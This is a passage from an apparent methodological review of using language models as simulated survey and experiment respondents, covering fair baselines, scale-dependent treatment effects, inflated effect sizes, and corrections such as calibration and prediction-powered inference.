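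Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl scored the predictions with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses on a rating scale. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from how often each side gives each answer. In the example where 70% of people choose the target, all three simulators have a kappa of zero because none of them has any information about individuals.

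In a public survey about automated cars, all three models beat the baselines no matter how many answers they were given. In an unpublished survey about light electric vehicles, no model beat the baselines when given 20% of the answers (about four per person). Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat them when given 50%, but only Gemini did when given 80%.

The baselines did about equally well in both surveys, so the questions in the unpublished one were probably not much harder to connect to one another. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models may have seen the public data, or many similar studies, in training. Comparing two surveys on different topics is not enough to confirm this or rule it out. Each model also rated certain questions too high or too low, and showing it more of a person's answers did not remove this shift.

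*Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) shows how much a person's earlier answers can matter. In three experiments, 561 people in the UK each made six choices between heating systems, between levels of insulation and similar retrofits, or between ways of owning the equipment. The models had to predict the sixth choice. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing and 60% for a *mixed logit*, a statistical model of choice that allows preferences to differ between people.

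The 77% required a prompt that listed the person's first five choices in the same experiment. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 scored 47%. The published human choices make it possible to work out a further baseline, the hit rate from always picking the most popular option:

| Experiment | Most popular option | DeepSeek-R1 without earlier choices | DeepSeek-R1 with earlier choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating system | 35% | 55% | 71% |
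| Retrofit | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| Ownership | 45% | 35% | 76% |
| Average | 43% | 47% | 77% |

In the retrofit experiment without earlier choices, DeepSeek-R1 chose a minor retrofit for 556 of the 561 people. Half of them had chosen it themselves, so the model scored 50% by giving almost everyone the same answer. In the ownership experiment, it mostly chose shared ownership while people preferred full ownership, so its similarly one-sided answers scored below the baseline.

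Given people's earlier choices, the model clearly learned something about individuals. How impressive its accuracy is depends on how well a simpler method, such as repeating the person's most frequent choice, would do with the same five choices. The mixed logit's 60% is a fair benchmark only if that model also used each person's earlier choices to predict the sixth. Even when DeepSeek-R1 reached 77%, its overall choice shares differed significantly from people's, so Wang and colleagues consider the simulations not yet good enough for practical use.

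### Baselines and scores for a fair test

The right test depends on what the researcher wants to claim. As Hung and colleagues argue, reproducing an aggregate pattern cannot justify a claim about individuals.

| Claim about the simulation | Baselines it should beat | Scores to report |
|---|---|---|
| It reproduces choice shares | Pooled human shares; an even split | Error in points for each condition; distance between whole distributions |
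| It knows which items people prefer | A simple rule, such as picking the cheaper product; answers to the most similar old question | Correlation, together with the slope and average error |
| It predicts individuals | The most common answer; a regression using the same personal details; the person's most frequent earlier choice | Brier or logarithmic score; agreement beyond chance |

The even split belongs in the table because a simulator can do well on some scores by answering almost at random. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) cites a test of 43 models against the American Community Survey in which a good match may have meant only that a group's answers were nearly even.

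Researchers should calculate each baseline from people who aren't in the test. The *PrivacySIM* baseline, for example, included the answers of the people it was predicting, which gave it a small advantage. Researchers should also ask some people the same question twice, because a hit rate of 68% is much better if people repeat their own choices only 74% of the time than if they always do.

For probabilities, choice researchers already have a suitable measure. McFadden's index, as SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* defines it, is:

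1 − ln L / ln L₀

Here L is the probability that the model assigns to all the observed choices together, and L₀ is the same probability under a model that knows only the overall choice shares. An ordinary fitted model scores between 0 and 1, but a simulator not fitted to the data can score below zero. When 70% of people choose the target, predicting 70% for everyone scores 0 and predicting 95% scores about −0.53. Predicting 100% has no finite score, because it assigns zero probability to the choices that 30% of people made. Researchers who estimate probabilities from a few model calls should therefore decide in advance how to handle unanimous answers.

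Whatever the score, a fair test also needs items on which most people reject the target, because a model that always chooses the target will wrongly predict most people's choices on those items.

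## When does a shifted baseline hide or exaggerate a treatment effect?

Many researchers simulate an experiment to find out how much a badge, a default or a message changes people's choices, and they may not care whether the choice shares are right. A treatment effect is the difference in shares between two conditions, so a model that overstates the target's share by 30 points in both still gets the effect right, as in the invented badge experiment. But shares cannot rise above 100%, so if a model's baseline share is too high, its error will often differ between the two conditions.

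### The same badge from different starting points

In the badge experiment, the badge raised the target's share from 50% to 65% among people and from 80% to 95% in the model. The *odds ratio* is the odds of choosing the target with the badge divided by the odds without it. People's odds rose from 1 to 1.86, an odds ratio of 1.86, and the model's rose from 4 to 19, an odds ratio of 4.75.

Now suppose that the badge multiplies the odds by 1.86, as it does for people, wherever the respondent starts:

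| Share without the badge | Share with the badge | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 31.7% | 11.7 |
| 50% | 65.0% | 15.0 |
| 80% | 88.1% | 8.1 |
| 95% | 97.2% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A badge that raises the human choice rate by 15 points raises a model's rate from 95% to only about 97%, even though the effect in log-odds is the same.

An effect of 2 points is also hard to detect. With the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 170 responses per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 50% to 65%, and about 1,160 for the rise from 95% to 97.2%. Someone who simulated only as many respondents as the human study had would miss the model's effect about four times out of five, and might conclude that the badge doesn't work.

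Extra calls cost little, but they stop helping to detect an effect when a model is almost certain of its choice. If a model's odds of choosing the target were already a million to one, as in the idealised calculation for RLHF, a badge that raised them to 1.86 million to one would almost always be undetectable with 10,000 calls per condition, because in nearly every experiment the model would choose the target on every call. Real simulations approach this ceiling on some questions. A Pew Research Center study by Smith (2026), *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents portray some answers as nearly universal.

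A shifted baseline can also exaggerate an effect, and a higher scale distorts effects differently. The next table uses the two invented models from the discussion of main effects. One shifts the baseline by adding 1.69 to people's log-odds, and the other raises the scale by multiplying them by 4. In every row, the treatment raises people's share by 15 points.

| People | Effect on the shifted model | Effect on the model with a higher scale |
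|---|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 17 points | 7 points |
| 50% to 65% | 7 points | 42 points |
| 70% to 85% | 4 points | 3 points |

The higher scale nearly triples an effect that starts from an even split and almost eliminates one that starts from a clear preference. So a researcher who finds that a model exaggerates an effect in one experiment cannot assume that it will do so in the next.

### Interactions that disappear on another scale

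Whether the badge works better on the model than on people depends on the unit of measurement, a problem psychologists have known about for decades. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so two changes that are equal in speed are unequal in travel time.

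The argument goes back to Loftus's *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), which was about memory research. Psychologists measured how often people answered correctly, but wanted to know how much information they had stored. Loftus took one invented result, in which recall fell faster in one condition than in the other, and drew four plausible curves linking the amount of stored information to the chance of a correct answer. With two of the curves, information also faded faster in that condition, but with the third it faded equally fast in both, and with the fourth it faded more slowly.

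An interaction is *removable* if a change of scale that preserves the order of the values would eliminate it. In the badge experiment, changing the scale creates an interaction instead, because effects that are equal in points become unequal in log-odds. Neither result shows that the badge influences the model more or less strongly.

No such change of scale can make the treatment effects on people and the model equal if the interaction is a *crossover*. An interaction crosses over if the treatment moves people and the model in opposite directions, or if the model is above people in one condition and below them in the other. The organ donation experiment by Peng and colleagues probably produced a crossover, with slightly fewer donors among the digital twins than among people under one default and many more under the other.

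In an experiment with two types of respondent and two conditions, a quick check is to compare the size of the interaction with the two main effects. According to *Buy three but get only two*, the smallest of these three effects is always uninterpretable, so an interaction smaller than both main effects is removable. This will be common in comparisons of people and models, where the main effect of respondent type is often large and a well-chosen nudge usually moves both groups in the same direction.

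Wagenmakers and colleagues concluded that most experimental psychologists were still unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus described it. They based this on citations, textbooks, published articles, and the answers of students and faculty they questioned. They also warn that ceilings are not the only cause, because an interaction can appear or vanish on another scale even when every value is far from the limits.

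### Percentage points or log-odds?

The right scale depends on what the researcher wants to know. A shop deciding whether to pay for badges cares about extra sales, so percentage points are the right unit. Among 1,000 visitors, the badge produces 150 extra sales if the baseline is 50% and about 22 if it is 95%. To predict extra sales, the model therefore needs the correct baseline as well as the correct odds ratio.

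Log-odds are instead suited to testing whether the badge adds as much to the target's value for the model as for people. In the logistic equation, adding a fixed amount to an option's value changes its log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever the starting point. The comparison is valid only if the equation is correct and its scale is the same for the model and people.

Other rules are just as plausible. For example, the badge might win over a fixed fraction of the shoppers who would otherwise have chosen the other product. It won over 30% of such people (15 of every 50) and 75% of such simulated respondents (15 of every 20). Under this rule, the human effect would raise a share of 95% to 96.5%, rather than to 97.2%. Data from two conditions cannot show which rule is correct. Loftus similarly argues that knowing only that a curve is S-shaped, like the logistic curve, is no better than knowing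 only that it rises.

Researchers can at least report all four choice shares, so that readers can calculate the effect on any scale. Readers cannot recover the shares from an odds ratio or a difference in points alone.

### When answers vary too little

Psychologists usually report effects in a third unit, which is especially misleading for language models. Cohen's d, the commonest *standardised effect size*, is:

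d = (mean with treatment − mean without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much respondents within a condition differ from one another. Suppose a message raises the average rating on a seven-point scale from 4.0 to 4.5, for both people and a model. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, their d is 0.33. For the same half-point change, the model's d is 1.0 if its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 5.0 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

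A shifted baseline can also exaggerate a treatment effect on choices when the effect is measured by Cohen's d, which divides the difference between conditions by the standard deviation. Yes-or-no answers vary less near 0% and 100%, so the same difference gives a larger d there. In the badge experiment, a 15-point effect gives a d of about 0.31 for people and 0.47 for the model. When a model gives the same answer in every run of both conditions, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

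Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested how much this matters in practice. They used 14 studies from Many Labs 2, the replication project that Park and colleagues had also used. In that project, nine of the 14 original findings replicated with human participants. In one of the studies, more people say they would travel 20 minutes to save $20 when the item costs $30 than when it costs $250.

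The researchers collected 1,000 responses per set-up from GPT-4o and from small versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Mistral, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. At the two lowest temperatures, 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effect sizes were above 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. No effect size in the Many Labs project, including the original studies, was above 2.0. In most of the studies, effects shrank as the temperature rose, probably mainly because the answers became more spread out. The histograms of answers widened at higher temperatures with no other visible shift.

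Low temperatures also hid effects. At a temperature of 0.1, Llama detected only 13% of the findings that had replicated with people, compared with 50% at a temperature of 1. For Mistral, the figure rose from 22% to 71%. Some of the misses occurred because the answers were too uniform to calculate an effect, which the researchers counted as a failure to replicate. In three cases, changing the temperature reversed the direction of an effect that was significant both times. But at the highest temperature, 1.5, Qwen and Mistral gave usable data for only five of the 14 studies.

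### A large replication and its false alarms

The largest replication of this kind, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), also found inflated effects. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on the materials of 156 published psychology and management experiments in which participants read and respond to a scenario.

| Outcome | Range across the three models |
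|---|---|
| Human main effects that the model replicated | 73–81% |
| Human interactions that the model replicated | 46–63% |
| Size of the model's effects relative to people's | about 2 to 3 times |
| Significant results where people had shown none | 68–83% |

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, an article about the version published in *Nature Computational Science*, gives the same figures for main effects and null results. It reports nearly 700 tests of main effects and over 160 of interactions. In the article, Li attributes the inflation to both larger differences between groups and smaller differences within them, as repeated calls go to essentially the same respondent.

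Cui and colleagues measured effects with Fisher's z, which is based on the correlation between condition and answer. For small and medium effects, it behaves much like d. If a model reproduced the human difference in means exactly but had only a half to a third of the human spread, its z would be about two to three times the human z. A narrow spread could therefore account for all of the inflation, though Li's explanation suggests that it accounts for only part.

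The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the models found a significant effect about as often when people had shown none as they replicated an effect that people had shown. On these figures, a significant result from a simulation is hardly any evidence that people will respond to the treatment. Some of the human null results may be wrong, because a small study can easily miss a real effect, and Cui and colleagues note that the models' cleaner data might reveal effects that human noise obscures. But it seems unlikely that more than two thirds of published null results are wrong, and they also warn of overestimated effects.

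We would expect the lower success rate for interactions if models get the direction of effects right more often than their size. A main effect replicates if it has the right sign and is significant, whereas an interaction depends on one effect being larger than another. But neither criterion requires an effect to be the right size. In a 2025 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman criticised replications with language models for checking whether effects have the same direction while ignoring big differences in size.

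*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compares language models with people in nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. Several non-reasoning GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models often matched the direction and significance of the human effects. But the spread of their answers was often wrong, and they missed the extreme answers and separate clusters found in people's decisions.

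### Right effects from wrong levels

Some simulations do predict treatment effects well. This is compatible with wrong choice shares, because an error in the effect is the difference between two other errors:

error in effect = error in treatment share − error in control share

Here are two invented models and a treatment with a small effect on people:

| Respondent | Control | Treatment | Effect |
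|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 53% | +3 points |
| Model A | 80% | 83% | +3 points |
| Model B | 52% | 51% | −1 point |

Model A misses both shares by 30 points in the same direction, so the errors cancel and it gets the effect exactly right. Model B misses each share by 2 points, but in opposite directions, and its effect has the wrong sign. Real treatment effects are often only a few points, so a simulation can get them badly wrong even when its shares are quite accurate.

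The best-known success in predicting treatment effects with a language model is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated the responses of a representative sample of Americans in every condition, and the researchers estimated each effect by subtracting the responses in one condition from those in another. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions.

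A correlation this high means GPT-4 could usually tell stronger treatments from weaker ones, but the sizes it predicted could still be wrong. Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes in a commentary on the version published in *Nature* that the predicted effects were about twice as big as the real ones.

An estimate that doubles the true effect is a serious error for anyone planning a study. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who relied on the doubled estimate would recruit only a quarter of the people required. A study designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect would then have about a 29% chance of detecting it. The doubling would not matter for choosing which of ten messages to test on people. Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts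 was more accurate than using either alone.

A model can also forecast an experiment's results instead of answering as a participant. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared model and human forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effect sizes at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Success on one experiment may not carry over to others. *Simulating Public Opinion* cites a test on 319 field experiments in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and of non-Western countries.

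### Do realistic answers lead to accurate effects?

A researcher simulating a new experiment has no human treatment effect to compare with the simulated one. Researchers usually check instead whether the simulated answers resemble people's. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this check works.

Li and Ji's main data came from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each person was in a control group or received one of 11 interventions meant to increase concern about climate change, such as reading a message about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured as the number of trees (up to eight) each participant planted through a work task. Li and Ji put all three on a scale from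 0 to 100.

GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated every participant at temperature 0. Each prompt described the person's age, gender, country, education, possessions, political views and estimate of the scientific consensus, and included any intervention text the person had received. Li and Ji then calculated the error in answers, which is the average distance between a simulated person's score and the real person's, and the error in effects, which is the distance between the simulated and actual treatment effects. They compared the models with two regressions that predicted scores from the same personal details.

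| Predictor | Error in answers | Error in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0–23.7 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The language models' error in answers was only 1.07 times that of the regressions, but their error in effects was 2.10 times as large. The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji trained them on human answers from every condition, including the treated ones. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about whether a better simulation is possible without such data. It does show that two methods can look equally realistic when one estimates effects much less accurately.

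Choosing the most realistic prompt usually made the estimated treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji tried several prompts on the control group, as a researcher without treatment data would have to. The most realistic prompt, which added the real answers of six similar people from the same country, had the lowest error in answers for all three models. But it increased the error in effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, that error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points for Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 for Claude.

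Another prompt had the model infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting the answers. This reduced the error in treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations, to 5.4–5.8 points overall, but had mixed results for realism. A researcher who chose prompts by realism would probably have rejected it.

The prompt with real answers may have failed because its six examples came from the same experimental condition as the simulated person. Treated and untreated respondents therefore saw different examples as well as different interventions. If the model followed the most common answer among the examples, a small difference between conditions could become a very large one. Li and Ji did not test this explanation in isolation.

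Realistic answers were no better as a guide to which countries' treatment effects a simulation would estimate accurately. Across countries, models and prompts, the rank correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was 0.10. Of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini's answers were most realistic, only three (Chile, China and Portugal) were also among the ten with the most accurate effects, and chance alone would produce one or two.

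The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because sampling noise would weaken any correlation. The 59,508 participants were spread over 62 countries and 12 conditions, which leaves only about 80 per group. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of 30 points, the measured effect in one country has a standard error of nearly 5 points. That noise cannot explain a rise in error from 8 points to 44.

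Action was the hardest outcome to predict. In the human data, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with planting trees (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Li and Ji suggest that the models predict people's actions partly from their beliefs. Li and Ji also rewrote three interventions to argue the opposite case. The simulated effects on belief and policy support generally shifted in the expected direction, but the effects on action followed no consistent pattern.

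The researchers acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Telling the model to treat attitudes and behaviour separately made its estimates for behaviour worse for all three interventions. The prompt about values, which tied belief to behaviour most tightly, produced the most accurate effect estimates.

Li and Ji repeated the main comparison with two more climate experiments. One tested six ways of protecting people against climate disinformation, with 5,948 participants in 12 countries. The other tested two messages about the scientific consensus, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries. Neither experiment showed a consistent relationship between realism and accurate treatment effects.

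All three experiments are about climate change, and they used small, inexpensive models that developers have since surpassed. Newer models might have much smaller errors in effects. Even then, realistic answers would not prove that a simulated effect is accurate, because a model's answers can be close to people's in both conditions while the difference between conditions is wrong. Hewitt and colleagues had good results with a larger model, and they checked its predictions against real treatment effects. Li and Ji recommend the same check wherever real effects are available. Otherwise, they would use simulated effects only to generate hypotheses and choose which treatments to test on people.

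## How can the shift be corrected, and what do the corrections cost?

Researchers can change how a model gives its answers, adjust the answers afterwards, or retrain the model. Changing the answer format needs little or no human data. Adjusting the answers needs a human sample, and retraining needs thousands of human answers and a model whose weights the researcher can change.

In their review of validation practice, Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated answers. In the *heuristic* approach, researchers show that a model resembles people in one setting, often after improving the prompt, and then trust its answers in a related setting. In *statistical calibration*, they measure the model's errors on a human sample and correct the estimate for them. Only calibration comes with a statistical guarantee, because a model that is accurate overall can still make errors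 that vary with whatever the researcher is studying. In one simulation they cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### Asking for text instead of a number

When models rate products from 1 to 5, their answers tend to cluster, much as they do in forced choices. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to fix this by changing the answer format. The data came from 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. The respondents mostly answered 4 or 5, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, given their demographic details, mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5.

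The researchers then asked the models to reply in a sentence or two, such as "I'd probably buy it". They used embeddings to compare each reply's meaning with five reference statements, one for each rating, and assigned more probability to ratings whose statements were closer to the reply. In a simpler variant, the same model read the reply and picked a single rating.

The table shows how closely the ratings matched people's. The measure is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so 1 is a perfect match.

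| Answer format | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Text that the model then rates | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Text compared with reference statements | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The ranking of products improved less because it was already good. With direct ratings, the correlation between GPT-4o's average ratings and people's was 80% of the correlation between two halves of the human sample. With reference statements, this rose to 90%.

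The method did not correct the size of the differences between products. The models' average ratings were much more spread out than people's, and unattractive products scored too low. A company would usually learn which product people prefer, but would overestimate how strongly they prefer it.

The human-like spread of ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks. The method converts each reply into probabilities for all five ratings, so even a thousand identical replies would produce a spread. Maier and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PyMC Labs and at Colgate-Palmolive, also adjusted the reference statements by hand for these same 57 surveys, so the method may work less well on new surveys and did not entirely avoid using human data.

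Adjusting a prompt until the rating levels look right can make a model much worse at telling good products from bad ones. In one extra experiment, the researchers removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompt. Its ratings then matched people's better than before (0.91), with the same overall average of 4.0, but its ranking of the products fell from 92% of the attainable correlation to 50%.

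### Asking for a distribution

A researcher can also ask the model what percentage of shoppers would choose each product. This helps because tuned models can often describe a distribution better than they can sample from it.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, tested whether such answers are stable. They gave nine open models a traveller's age group, education and departure airport, and asked for the probability of flying to each of 300 American airports. They repeated each request up to 20 times. Each model's few most likely destinations soon stopped changing, and the remaining variation was mostly among the unlikely ones.

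However, different models gave very different distributions. Across Llama models of different sizes, the five most likely destinations were the same in fewer than 13% of cases. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models and 0.13 to 0.33 between versions of the prompt, so the choice of model mattered more than the wording.

When stated distributions conflict, at most one can match the human distribution, and repeating the question does not show which one. Huang and colleagues measured repeatability rather than agreement with real travellers. A stated distribution also contains no individual answers, so it cannot show whether the people who choose one product also choose another.

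### Fitting an intercept and a slope

With human choice shares for some items, a researcher can estimate how the model's shares relate to people's and apply the same correction to other items. On the log-odds scale, the simplest correction is a straight line:

corrected log-odds = c + s × model's log-odds

The intercept, c, raises or lowers every item by the same amount, which corrects a baseline shift. The slope, s, corrects a difference in scale. A slope below 1 makes an overly decisive model less so by moving its choices closer together.

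In this invented example, the model doubles people's log-odds and adds 1. Subtracting 1 corrects the baseline, and halving the result also corrects the scale, so c is −0.5 and s is 0.5.

| Item | People | Model | Baseline corrected | Baseline and scale corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 55% | 31% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 86% | 69% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 94% | 85% | 70% |

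Correcting only the baseline gives the right average, 50%, but makes item 1 look far less popular than it is. The model's original 33% was nearly right because its two errors happened to cancel.

Neither correction can fix a wrong ordering. Suppose people choose a fifth item 70% of the time and the model chooses it 55% of the time. The line predicts 40%, the same as for item 2. Any line with a positive slope keeps the items in the model's order, and a negative slope would reverse the whole order, including the items the model ranked correctly. The line also cannot help if the model chooses the target every time, because every item then gets the same prediction.

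The human sample has to include more than two conditions to test the line, because a line can always pass through two points. In the badge experiment, a slope of 0.40 and an intercept of −0.55 would reproduce both human shares exactly, even if they fit no other product. Items that people reject are especially useful, both for testing the line and for distinguishing a shift from a change in scale.

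The model's shares are now on the horizontal axis, so random error in them flattens this line. Extra model calls reduce this error and are cheap. Hullman and colleagues describe similar corrections that fit a line to the raw answers instead of log-odds. These are simpler, but a straight line in percentage points can predict shares below 0% or above 100%.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects a particular estimate, such as a choice share or treatment effect, without assuming that the model's errors are linear. It requires model answers for the people in the human sample and for a much larger group from the same population.

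Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of shoppers would choose the coffee maker with the badge. She simulates 10,000 shoppers, and 95% of them choose it. She also surveys 200 real shoppers, of whom 63% choose it, and simulates those same 200, of whom 94% choose it. For these 200 shoppers, the real share is 31 points lower than the simulated share. Subtracting 31 points from the large simulation's 95% gives a corrected estimate of 64%.

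The result is one point above the human sample's 63%. The simulated versions of the 200 shoppers chose the target slightly less often than simulated shoppers in general, which suggests that the 200 were slightly less keen on it than the population. The method can be written as an adjustment to the human estimate:

estimate = H − λ × (M₂₀₀ − M₁₀₀₀₀)

H is the human share, and the two Ms are the model's shares for the matched sample and the large simulation. The weight λ is 1 in the example. If the researcher sets it to 0, she ignores the model. To estimate a treatment effect, she makes this calculation for both conditions and subtracts one result from the other.

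A constant baseline shift cancels out, because it raises both of the model's shares equally. Larger samples bring the estimate closer to the truth even if the model is badly biased. But precision improves only if the model can predict which people will choose the target. With unlimited model calls and the best λ, the *effective sample size*, the number of people who would give the same precision without a model, is:

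effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

Here n is the number of real people and ρ is the correlation between their answers and the model's predictions. A correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to surveying about 10% more people, 0.5 to surveying a third more, and 0.7 to nearly doubling the sample. Gemini's correlation of 0.28 in the European survey would be equivalent to adding less than 9%. A model that always chooses the target adds no information, so the best estimate is the one from the human answers alone.

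Gains in practice have been similarly small. In a study reviewed by Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. If the formula for a simple average roughly applies, that implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions. Another study in the review found gains of up to 14% on two large social surveys.

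Better models may improve these figures, but no method can fully predict people's answers. The review also raises the practical concern that a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure the model's errors reliably may already have enough to answer the original question.

Assigning human respondents to the questions where they are most useful can help more than the correction itself. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, tested this on the Twin-2K-500 panel and a large American election survey. With the same number of people per question, prediction-powered inference lowered the squared error by only 3.6% in the panel and 1.5% in the election survey. The best weight on the model was zero for 26 of the 68 panel questions and 40 of the 133 election questions.

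They then used earlier surveys to predict which questions would have the most uncertainty left after the correction, and assigned more people to those. The total reductions in error rose to 11.4% and 10.5%, equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer human answers. But when a model predicts individuals poorly, the remaining uncertainty is almost the same as the ordinary variance of human answers. Much of the gain may therefore come from knowing which questions divide people, and an archive of human surveys could show that without a language model.

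### The same human data without the model

A correction can greatly improve a simulation and still leave it no better than ignoring the simulation altogether. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) provides an example. GPT-4o repeated three foreign-policy experiments in which people had decided alone, in groups of equals, or as leaders with advisers. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved.

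The uncorrected simulation correctly predicted the direction of the human effect in five of the six group comparisons. It predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately, so the researchers applied prediction-powered inference with different shares of the human data.

For people deciding alone, the median error in the treatment effects, averaged over the three experiments, was 0.224 on the experiments' own answer scales. It fell to 0.112 with 25% of the human answers, 0.065 with 50% and 0.038 with 75%. However, the researchers measured error against the result in the full human sample, which included the answers they used for the correction, so with 100% of the human answers the error would be zero however bad the model was.

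A separate comparison shows what the model added. It uses mean errors, which are not comparable with the medians above, and again 25% of the human answers:

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Human answers alone | 0.086 |
| Prediction-powered inference, estimated weight | 0.085 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 0.100 |

So nearly all the improvement came from the human answers. The estimated weights were typically only 0.11 to 0.12, and giving the model's answers full weight made the estimate worse. We would expect this from a weak correlation, because if the model's answers vary as much as people's, full weight reduces the error only when the correlation exceeds 0.5.

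Zhu and colleagues also tested samples that overrepresented certain kinds of people, where a model might help fill the gaps. At full weight, the correction reduced the error in 40.7% of 120,000 simulated samples, but increased the average error in every experiment and at every sample size. They recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people, and their results support that use more strongly than combining model and human data.

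### Can a calibration carry over to a new treatment?

The largest savings would come from learning a correction on old experiments and applying it to a new treatment that no person has seen. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when this is valid. They treat the model's answer as a *surrogate* for the human one, a concept borrowed from medicine, where a measure such as blood pressure stands in for an outcome that is harder to observe, such as a later stroke.

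The researcher first uses human data to estimate μ(X, M), the average human answer among people with characteristics X for whom the model answers M. She then simulates the new experiment, replaces each of the model's answers with the corresponding μ, and subtracts:

effect = average μ(X, M) with treatment − average μ(X, M) without it

This equals the human effect only if treatment is randomly assigned and two further assumptions hold. *Surrogacy* means that, given a person's characteristics and the model's answer, knowing whether the person was treated does not help predict the human answer. This fails if, for example, a badge's bright colour attracts shoppers but the model reads only its text. *Comparability* means that the relationship between model and human answers is the same in the old human data and the new simulation. The two sets of data must also overlap, because we cannot use human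 data on unpopular products to learn how to correct answers about popular ones.

These assumptions are weaker than requiring the model to answer like people. The model may choose the target far too often, as long as its answers change between conditions in a way that lets researchers infer the human change. If it chooses the target 100% of the time in both conditions, researchers can't infer anything about the human change from its answers.

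Random variation between calls causes another error, because one noisy answer is a poor guide to the model's average answer. Under a linear calibration, the estimated effect shrinks to R times the true effect, where:

R = V / (V + σ²/K)

V is the variance of the model's average answer among people with the same characteristics, σ² is the variance between repeated calls, and K is the number of calls averaged for each person. If V and σ² are equal, a single call recovers half the effect and ten calls recover about 91%.

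Persson and colleagues at Spotify tested the framework on real headlines from the website Upworthy. In 417 experiments, readers had randomly seen either a headline that asked a question or one that did not. GPT-4o-mini estimated the percentage of readers who would click on each headline, and the researchers averaged ten estimates. They calibrated the estimates for each group of experiments using real clicks from other experiments.

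| Source of estimate | Effect of a question on clicks, in percentage points | Share of human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two are machine-learning methods that can fit curves as well as lines. The paper describes them as closing the gap, meaning their difference from the human effect was no longer statistically significant, but their best estimates still missed about a third of the effect. The uncorrected model understated the effect here, so a rule of thumb such as halving every simulated effect would have increased the error.

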